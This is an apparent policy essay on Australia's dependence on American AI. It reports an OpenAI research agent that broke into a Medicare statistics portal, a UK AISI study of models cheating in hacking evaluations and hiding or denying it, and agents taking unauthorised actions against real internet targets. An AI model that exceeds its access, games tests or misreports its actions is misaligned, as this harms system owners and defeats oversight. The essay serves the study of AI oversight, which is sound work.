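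Hosting the model in Sydney would not have avoided the order, because it also covered transfers within a foreign country. A copy of the weights inside an Australian government facility would have kept working. But Mythos 5 was only three days old at the time, so such a copy would almost certainly have been of an earlier model.

Negotiating costs little, but building bargaining power is expensive, and Merchant concedes that none of Australia's assets yet gives it enough. Her most developed proposal concerns gallium, a metal used in making chips. She projects that Australia will supply 32 per cent of the processed gallium produced outside China by 2028–29, or 55 per cent if it adds a second refinery at Pinjarra in Western Australia. The second refinery would require approval for a mine and probably some public money. The projections also assume that every announced plant opens on time and runs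 at full capacity, which seldom happens with mining projects.

She also wants Australia to host the training of American frontier models, because a company could not easily move expensive hardware out of the country. Australia has the land, sunlight and security record for this, but it would need new power supplies, faster approvals and changes to copyright arrangements, so gaining that leverage would take years.

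Merchant rejects threats to withhold minerals or land. She argues that the United States values Australia as a supplier because it trusts Australia, and that a threat would destroy that trust. This is sensible, but in June Australians lost access on the same terms as everyone else, even though relations with Washington had not broken down. Trust may help Australia in negotiations, but it helps less when an official can send a letter to one company without consulting the State Department.

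### Building in Australia

Writers in The Strategist, the journal of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, want more independence. Some say Australia should control the most critical layers of the technology and buy the rest, while others want an Australian model even if it trails the best American ones. Merchant cites a proposal to spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories" and considers it the most detailed Australian case for building. That is at least A$900 million a year, or 120 times the average annual budget of Australia's AI Safety Institute.

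She doubts that the money would buy anything useful. She cites an estimate that developing frontier models costs around US$500 billion, which is far more than training any single model costs and so presumably includes data centres and years of successive models. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, developing frontier models would still cost at least ten times the Australian proposal. France and Canada have invested heavily in their own companies, Mistral and Cohere, but both companies have fallen further behind and turned towards selling tools to businesses.

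The French and Canadian experience is good evidence against trying to catch up. It is weaker evidence against building a modest model, because a clinic or council would want dependable business tools in a long cut-off. Merchant's cost objection still applies, because importing a model is cheaper than building one while access stays open.

Small Australian projects already exist. In 2025, the Melbourne company Maincode announced a language model called Matilda, and Sovereign Australia AI announced one called Ginan. Neither is a frontier model. They are attractive here mainly because an Australian owner could keep them running whatever the US government did.

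In June, however, a finished Australian model would have changed almost nothing, because the older Claude models were still available and would probably have been stronger. An Australian model is insurance against a much broader cut-off, in which one or more American companies withdrew everything they sold. Such a cut-off seems unlikely because it would badly damage the American AI industry, but the harm to Australia would be far greater. Nobody has a good estimate of the probability, so the value of the insurance is hard to judge.

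The case for owning more of the computing is a little stronger than Merchant allows. She argues that an Australian cloud company would still need American chips, so the country would only exchange one dependence for another. But an American company can cut off a cloud service within hours, whereas chips already installed in Canberra would keep working for years after the last shipment. That would give Australia time to find other suppliers or negotiate. As she says, owning enough computing for all Australian use would be far too expensive, and she rightly treats sensitive government work as a separate problem.

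She also considers betting on a new kind of AI that needs much less computing power. She objects that a better method would probably still improve with more computing power, so the richest companies would benefit most. It would also take years to develop and might not work.

### Specialities, local suppliers and a spare model

Writers at the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy research body in Sydney, propose that Australia choose a few specialities instead of building a general-purpose model. This could cost far less, and Australia already has strengths in areas such as computer vision and medical data. It would not have restored anyone's access in June. Over several years, a speciality that American companies needed might give Australia some bargaining power, but as with gallium, that would depend on whether those companies could easily get it elsewhere.

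Local technology firms want the government to buy more from Australian suppliers. They would profit from this, but government purchases can also help a young company survive, and agencies could redirect money they already planned to spend. However, many Australian products run on imported models. An Australian-owned medical assistant built on Fable 5 would have failed on 13 June exactly as an American one did.

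A purchasing rule would do more for security if it required suppliers to have a backup model and prove that they could switch to it. The government could have written this requirement into contracts before June at little cost. GovAI's brokerage layer already makes switching easier for public servants, but it still takes work. For example, a different model may leave out a dosage that the first model always included in discharge letters, so someone has to test for such omissions before patients are affected.

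An Australian organisation could run an open-weight model on computers in Australia as a backup. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months overall. UK AISI estimates that two Chinese models trail by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If those estimates applied on 12 June, an Australian organisation with enough chips could have switched to a model with roughly the general ability of the best closed models from February. On hacking tasks, the backup would have matched the best closed models from some time between November and February, before the announcement of Mythos Preview.

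The fallback is more than enough for most office work, though not for a security agency. Setting it up would probably take weeks or months, and the cost would depend mostly on how many people had to use it at once. A few hundred officials could share a small installation, but keeping spare computers for the whole country would be wasteful.

The lag could grow if developers stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models. Both estimates also compare performance on tests, and a model that nearly matches another on a test may be less reliable in a hospital ward. Merchant rules out China as a source for national security work and the most important commercial uses. An agency that ran a Chinese model on its own computers would not have to send data to China, but the model could still contain political bias or weaknesses from its training. The Australian institute could test for both.

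## June to November 2026: the OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

A week after Anthropic switched off its two newest models, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme run by the federal agency Services Australia. The model was working as an agent, carrying out a task by itself with tools such as a web browser. The break-in happened early on Friday 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so published dates differ. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The Australian government did not know about the break-in until OpenAI sent an email in September.

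### What the agent reached

OpenAI was giving its models research questions like those a user might ask and expected them to find the answers in published statistics. One question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement, which describes the model as experimental, for internal use only, and lacking the full safeguards of the company's public products.

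The agent had already failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on emails the government tabled in Parliament in November. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the restrictions. It ran commands on the server, read internal files and source code, and wrote files of its own.

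The portal holds totals for researchers, such as spending on a type of medicine, and is separate from the systems that handle people's claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records, and the government has reported none. The access was more worrying than the data, because someone who can run commands on a government server might be able to alter official figures or look for a way into other systems.

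OpenAI's first account appears to have been wrong on one point. In an email on 10 September, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open a system. Its public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have found more as its review went on. Between the email and the statement, Services Australia repeated the earlier version in a briefing for its minister, Katy Gallagher, even though the agency was checking its own logs at the time.

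The government was also too reassuring at first about three other agencies whose sites OpenAI's models had visited. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described those visits on 24 September as "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. OpenAI's own account, published five days later, was less tidy:

| Agency | What OpenAI's models did |
|---|---|
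| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that appear to have been public; tried to get round access controls and failed |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system for survey totals |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used a public crime-mapping tool, which also returned technical settings and logs |

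OpenAI could not tell how much of the Victorian material the department had meant to leave open. It found no access to individual health or crime records at any of the three. Still, a minister would be unlikely to call it normal for a member of the public to try to get round a statistics agency's access controls.

### Where the time went

The break-in and the closing of the portal were 88 days apart.

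| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 5 |
| 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, tells the public | 9 |

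OpenAI began to review its old training and evaluation runs only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. By October the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 processors to search 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI says its current monitoring would have flagged the Medicare activity for urgent review by staff. If so, the first 54 days were mostly the result of weak monitoring in June.

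The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person on 1 September and did not mention the break-in, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

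OpenAI eventually wrote to an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. Services Australia's staff check it once a day, and they saw the message almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began to confirm the flaw on Monday. On Tuesday they rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate and, about half an hour later, took the portal offline. A phone call from OpenAI to the directorate would probably have saved most of the five days between the message and the shutdown.

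The Australian institute heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. That Saturday, someone in Gallagher's office asked Garrett McDonald, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia, whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his team had focused on confirming the flaw, fixing it and looking for further damage. He offered to "circle back with them next week", and the staffer suggested Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Kate Conroy, who runs the institute, contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

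McDonald was right to treat an open hole in a server as more important than a courtesy call. But the institute was the obvious place to ask what else such an agent might have tried and which records to demand from OpenAI, and nobody seems to have thought of asking it until the question of appearances came up.

The government also wanted some control over publicity. McDonald told the minister's office he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the break-in without mutual consent. Albanese announced the break-in from New York five days after his office learned of it. The delay seems reasonable, since the government was still working out which other systems the models had reached.

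### OpenAI's apology and testimony

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled the incident. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, after Altman declined to appear. Asked why the company had not called ministers, Kwon said staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts. OpenAI said it would now notify the people affected even when its information was incomplete.

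Kwon called the break-in "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that nobody might have discovered it if OpenAI had not sent its email. His answers suggest a weakness in Australia's defences, since the government relied on OpenAI to tell it about a fairly simple intrusion.

OpenAI has since cut live internet access from the research environments involved, so its models now use stored copies of web pages. It also paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the committee alarms now go off during training if a model misuses the internet. He said this had allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, a great improvement on the earlier 83 days. If that hack was new, however, the other precautions had failed to prevent it.

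Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, but no outsider has checked this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's search covers agent testing only back to November 2025. Australia has to rely on each company to search records that only it holds.

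### Which safeguards would have helped

The judgements in this table are rough, because they depend on how well somebody would have applied each safeguard in June.

| Safeguard | Would it have prevented the break-in? | Would it have detected it? | Would it have shortened the episode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Very unlikely | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly | Possibly, with access to the logs | Probably, if they could tell governments |
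| Compulsory incident reporting | Not directly | No | Yes, by up to four weeks |
| Better defended government sites | Probably, at this portal | Possibly | Yes, if staff noticed the intrusion |
| Tighter controls on training | Very probably | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Yes |

A test in Canberra would have missed this model because OpenAI never meant to release it and so had no release candidate to send. The model was also running in OpenAI's training and evaluation, where a developer may change a model from one week to the next, so a copy tested in May might have behaved differently in June.

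Testing could have helped indirectly. Suppose the Australian institute had given one of OpenAI's public models a hard research question and a mock government website, and the model had broken into the site to get the answer. OpenAI might then have restricted its training runs, or Services Australia might have checked its portals. Such a break-in is plausible, because UK AISI has seen models take unsanctioned actions in its own tests. But someone would have had to think of the test, and OpenAI or Services Australia would have had to act on the result.

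Australia could ask to test models before developers give them internet access for training, instead of before release. That would close the gap in principle. But Australia would have to ask an American company for access to unfinished models that no Australian uses, and the Australian institute's memorandum with Anthropic does not promise access even to finished models before release.

Embedded evaluators would have been better placed. In May, without any special tools, they could have asked why experimental models without full safeguards had live internet access. To find the break-in, they would have had to persuade OpenAI to build the monitoring it built later, because its review covered billions of runs, too many to read. They might have been most useful after 12 August, when someone independent could have insisted that OpenAI tell the Australian government that week. This assumes that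 their contract let them talk to a foreign government, and the outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack had much less freedom than that.

A reporting duty could shorten the 29 days between detection and notification, but not the 54 days before detection. If the law had required a report within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and a duty to report gives a careless company a reason to look less hard, so the law also needs to include a duty to monitor.

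Better domestic defences would have helped against criminals as well as OpenAI's agent, and the Australian government can build them without any developer's permission. The government already knew about the weakness in general terms. Before the break-in, the Department of Home Affairs issued an advisory warning agencies that frontier AI would make old systems and known flaws more dangerous, and the Medicare portal was an old system. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the department told agencies they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected. The Medicare case mostly supports that advice, because the same agent had failed to get past the controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

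The agent then tried another website. Defences are hard to rely on because an agent that can try many sites quickly needs only one weak one, and governments have many old websites. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised operators of online services to expect agents that find and exploit flaws quickly. Gallagher has asked for the portal's data to move to data.gov.au, the government's newer and better protected site. That would fix one portal and might make the figures easier to get legitimately.

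Detection in Australia is a more modest goal and may be the better one. Services Australia had logs, which its staff went through in September once they knew what to look for. It is uncertain whether an alarm could have picked out the agent in June, because its first requests resembled those of any researcher. Commands running and new files on the server should have been easier to notice.

Of these measures, controls on training come closest to solving the whole problem. A model that can see only stored copies of web pages cannot break into a live website, provided the barrier between the model and the internet holds. However, Australia could not apply these controls itself. Only OpenAI could, and it did so after the damage was done.

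### The rapid review

On the day Albanese disclosed the break-in, the government set up a taskforce to review it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the work with the Australian Signals Directorate and the Australian institute. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them, and announced obligations for AI companies and a new regulator.

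It has not published the review itself, apparently for national security reasons. Some details of the flaw should probably stay secret, but the public cannot check whether Services Australia could have spotted the agent in June. Nor can the public check the basis for Marles's comment, reported by Information Age, that the review showed "really good cybersecurity protections". That description is generous, given that the defences missed the agent for almost three months.

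The review recommended that the government consider a compulsory incident reporting scheme with deadlines. The scheme could cover misaligned behaviour by models (actions their developers did not intend) as well as cyber incidents, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays the Guardian's account. The wider scope matters because a rule limited to successful break-ins would have missed the agents' failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed attempts can give the government useful warning.

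The wording could also be far too broad. Models in training constantly do unintended things, and a regulator that received every example from billions of runs would find nothing useful in them. A sensible threshold might be any unauthorised attempt to access someone else's computer system. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* relays Charlton's comments to ABC, which set a simpler standard for the reports themselves. Charlton said a report should be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's had failed on all three counts.

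Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, though the government has not settled the deadline. The protection makes sense because disclosure is currently voluntary, and a company that expects a fine for reporting an incident may keep investigating instead. Full immunity would go too far, since a developer could then run risky training and avoid penalties for any harm by reporting it promptly each time. The government could protect companies that report while still penalising them for poor monitoring or for leaving out what they knew.

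The boldest recommendation was to consider a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Breaking into computers is already a crime in Australia, but the existing offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, argued that a company should never be able to plead that it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

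Nobody has tested whether OpenAI's conduct broke existing law. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary committee that they had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no criminal investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. HeadTopics wrote that the agent had broken no current law, but the lack of an investigation does not establish that. Government sources had thought a breach unlikely, but Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked him.

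Even the new offence might not cover a repeat of the June incident. Prosecutors could plausibly argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps, because it gave an experimental model live internet access without its full safeguards and removed that access afterwards. They would have more trouble proving harm. Albanese called the direct implications "minor", but warned that a similar incident elsewhere might be much more serious.

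## July to October 2026: what Britain's larger institute could and could not test

The Australian government learned of the Medicare break-in from OpenAI. Britain has spent far more than Australia on finding out for itself how models behave. Like Australia, it relies mostly on American models, since even Google DeepMind, based in London, belongs to an American company. UK AISI's annual budget is about 16 times the Australian institute's, so its record is probably the best guide to what an importing country gets for more money and staff.

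### What two years of testing produced

UK AISI published its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, two years after the institute opened. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, models could by then complete hour-long software engineering tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent two years earlier. They also outperformed researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge, and the length of some hacking tasks they could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. The department said the tests were controlled and did not measure the risk in ordinary use.

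Trends like these help governments decide how worried to be, but are less helpful to a hospital choosing between two products. Raconteur, a British business magazine, reported that by January 2026 UK AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute has named many more since, mostly in reports on hacking. Raconteur also noted that the findings are not binding, and that both developers had complained about differences between the British and American institutes' methods.

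UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements to get unreleased models for testing. Asked about making such tests compulsory, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the work in a written answer as voluntary collaboration with developers before and after release (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

For a while these agreements gave UK AISI very good access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government testers scores from its classifiers, the filters that judge whether a request is dangerous, to help them refine their attacks. At critical times the company was in touch with them daily. UK AISI reported that OpenAI also provided non-public tools and details of its safeguards. The developers benefited from having experts look for holes in their products, and the British government could examine a model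 while its developer could still change it. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Models that cheat in tests

In July 2026 UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of a problem that affects every testing body. The study counted how often models in hacking tests broke a task's rules, or went outside its limits, to reach the answer by a shortcut. All five models tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to.

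GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8 per cent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each model had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the differences between OpenAI's three models but probably not the gap between the highest and lowest rates. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. UK AISI concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal, not just its ability.

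The true rates are probably higher, because UK AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts for cheating and expects that the model missed some cases.

When asked whether they had cheated, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but a tester who relied on their answers would still have missed a lot of cheating.

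Reading a model's reasoning was not reliable either. Opus 4.7 can choose when to reason in writing, and it produced no written reasoning in 87 per cent of the cases where it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of cases. Sometimes a model's reasoning did discuss whether an action would break the rules, and the model then took the action anyway. UK AISI could not make the comparison for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because even it, a well-connected government tester, did not have full access to their reasoning.

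Undetected cheating makes a model's score too high. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly and gets the answers to another five by cheating, a tester who misses the cheating will report a success rate of 45 per cent. Counting those five runs as failures gives 40 per cent, which could be slightly too low, because the model might have solved some of the five honestly if it had kept trying.

An inflated score could lead a security agency to raise a false alarm, or a hospital to trust a model with work it cannot do. In a hacking test, though, a model that cheats by breaking into the testing software to find the answer has still shown some ability to hack, so the agency should not ignore the run even though the score is wrong.

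The rates of 7.8 to 14.1 per cent are for attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed, so they do not show how far off any score was. UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a result, and believe that no model has cheated successfully in the results they have reported, though they cannot rule out a case they missed.

At ten minutes a run, one person would need about two working weeks to check GPT-5.4's 475 runs. Cheating also badly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models. UK AISI worries that outside testers will have less time for such checks as developers release models faster. An Australian team with only a few evaluators would run short of time sooner.

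### Nineteen actions on the live internet

UK AISI had a more serious problem in the same month. It was running a hacking challenge on two practice networks, with seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions in its *Incident Report*, published about a week after it discovered the problem.

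Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

These rates are a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaves elsewhere. UK AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it often does to measure a model's full ability. Mistakes in the instructions made the challenge look impossible in some runs, which may have pushed the agents towards breaking the rules. However, some agents broke them even when they had what they needed to complete the challenge. Later agents reused material that earlier ones had left online, so the ten runs were not independent.

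UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but in the most serious case a person stopped the agent by looking at its malicious code and refusing to approve it. UK AISI acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour, far quicker than OpenAI responded to the Medicare break-in. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and it was general security monitoring that detected it, because the institute had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

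The incident also casts some doubt on what the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported when the Trends Report came out, that no model in UK AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. UK AISI is now reviewing past evaluations for similar incidents it may have missed. Developers have also found similar incidents. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 hacking evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations.

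UK AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also introducing monitors that can flag or block an action as it happens, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. These precautions need engineers, and restricting internet access can make a test less realistic, because a human attacker would have it.

The Australian institute would need similar precautions before its first serious hacking test. It can learn from Britain's mistake, but a team of perhaps 30 people across all its work would struggle to monitor agents that run overnight and through weekends. Without that supervision, Australian officials could have to explain to a foreign company why their agent had attacked it, much as OpenAI had to explain itself in Sydney. Running the tests without internet access would be safer, and a small team would lose only some of what it wanted to measure.

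### How Britain's access became uncertain

The American restrictions of June had already unsettled testing bodies in several countries. At a meeting in Seoul, delegates asked Washington to give them relevant information before taking similar steps, as Yoo (2026) reported in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that comparable American bodies did get the model, and that no developer had previously kept a major model from UK AISI before launch. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United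 States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that an unnamed American official said Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

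The American reason makes some sense, because whoever gets a strong hacking model first can look for flaws before other people have fixed them. But it is less convincing as a reason to withhold a model from UK AISI, which had helped American developers strengthen their safeguards. The official also described the review as American policy for "every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra unless American testers had finished testing it first.

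The delay matters even if Britain gets the model later. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later test can still find problems, but that UK AISI loses the chance to test while the developer can still change the safeguards before launch. Any weakness that only the British testers would have found would still be in the model at launch.

The White House reportedly reversed its decision within weeks. According to the Telegraph's report of 11 October, as summarised by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, lobbying by Narayan restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of President Trump, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*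 (2026).

The next day, Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that he did not list the others and that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. His statement is weak evidence that the restriction had ended, because the only model he named was Google's, and the White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic. He was confident that testing would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

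Better evidence came between 10 and 13 November, when UK AISI tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that OpenAI has confirmed UK AISI had a pre-release version. The position with Anthropic is less clear.

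| Model | Did UK AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No, and there is no public sign that it has tested the model since |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | Testing was under way by 12 October, but Narayan did not say when it began |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Yes |

UK AISI published the November results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers only OpenAI's models. The institute expects to test other developers' models "in the future".

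Those results also showed a limit in the tests themselves, unrelated to Washington. Zero Energy is a practice network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI spent five months designing and building it and expected that no public model would complete it in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that ran to the end.

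UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That claim needs qualifying, because a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes the error and reports that UK AISI kept internet access off throughout. No staff defended the network, so the test does not show whether the models could avoid being caught.

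Once a model passes a test every time, the test can no longer show much improvement in the next model. The newer Astra model did finish more cheaply, at a median of US$168 per successful run compared with US$429, so the test still has some use. But UK AISI will have to keep building harder networks, which take months to make and may be useful for only one generation of models. A smaller institute that tried to do the same could easily finish each test too late for it to be useful.

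### What Australia can take from British tests

Australia can use whatever Britain publishes. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and patch the remaining exposed ones within hours. An Australian agency with an old statistics portal could start following that advice the same day, without asking the US government or an American AI company.

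British methods are nearly as easy to share. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the American foreign-policy think tank CEPA, praises UK AISI for publishing its methods and findings through Inspect, its free testing software. The lessons from the July incident are also public, and an Australian team with enough engineers to apply them could avoid a serious mistake.

Tests of open-weight models do not depend on American consent either, so UK AISI can give Australia the complete transcripts if it wants to. These tests are becoming more useful as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In internal tests in 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months on hacking, and UK AISI has since found a narrower gap. It cautioned that this finding did not show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The National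 Cyber Security Centre nevertheless expects them to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. Britain's results on today's closed models therefore also give Australia some warning of what criminals may soon be able to download.

Early knowledge of a closed model is much harder to share, because UK AISI depends on the developer for access and may need the developer's permission to pass on its findings. If the US government wants to finish its own tests before Britain sees a model, Australia will be third in line at best.

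Relying on Britain also gives Australia little protection if the United States restricts access to a model. If the White House asks a developer not to release a new model abroad, Australia and Britain would both lose access, so Australia could neither test the model itself nor rely on British results. Results that Britain already has are safer. UK AISI had tested Fable 5 before Anthropic switched it off in June, and it kept what it had learned.

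A bigger budget would not solve this problem for the Australian institute. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 despite UK AISI's money and record. It is impossible to say how much of the later recovery came from the quality of British testing and how much from Britain's importance as an ally, but Australia currently has less of both.

British tests also leave out much of what Australia needs to know. The Trends Report concentrates on areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, where the answers are much the same in both countries. But UK AISI has little reason to check whether a model recognises melioidosis, a bacterial infection that doctors in Darwin see every wet season but most British doctors never do. It also has no obvious reason to test advice in an Aboriginal language, or to check whether a model confuses Australian welfare rules with British ones.

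The Australian institute could investigate most of these questions using the version of a model already on sale. It would not need help from the developer or from Washington as long as the model remained available to Australian customers.

The main exception is the security of Australian government systems. To test whether a new model could break into a copy of something like the Medicare portal, testers would want a version without safeguards, and for a closed model they would have to ask the developer for it. Even with that version, Britain could not easily run the test for Australia, because Australia would first have to hand over a realistic copy of the system, including its weaknesses.

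## October to December 2026: the move to compulsory evaluation

UK AISI and the Australian institute both need a developer's consent to test a closed model before release. In October 2026 a committee of the Australian Parliament recommended making independent evaluation of frontier models compulsory. The government accepted the recommendation four weeks later but had not published a bill by early December.

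The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had members from both major parties. The opposition proposed it and the government backed the idea in August, according to *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026). Testing frontier models was a small part of its work, which Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook* describes as ranging from national security to living standards.

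### The letter of 12 October

Less than eight weeks after the parties announced the committee, it sent Albanese early advice. Its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, signed a letter recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee also recommended requiring developers that deploy models or agents in Australia to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, citing ABC News. It wanted the government to monitor whether AI was helping people develop biological weapons and to immediately review the protections on government data.

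The Australian Signals Directorate had good reason to want compulsory reporting. Its director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told the committee the agency was "learning largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations" about agents that behaved abnormally or escaped, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'*. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the committee his company would support a compulsory reporting framework, so any dispute over reporting is likely to be about definitions and deadlines.

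AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's worry about interference. If officials influenced the wording, the close match between the letter and the government's later announcement is weaker evidence that the committee reached the same view independently. The Liberal signature still matters, because companies are more likely to prepare for rules that would survive a change of government.

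### The six obligations

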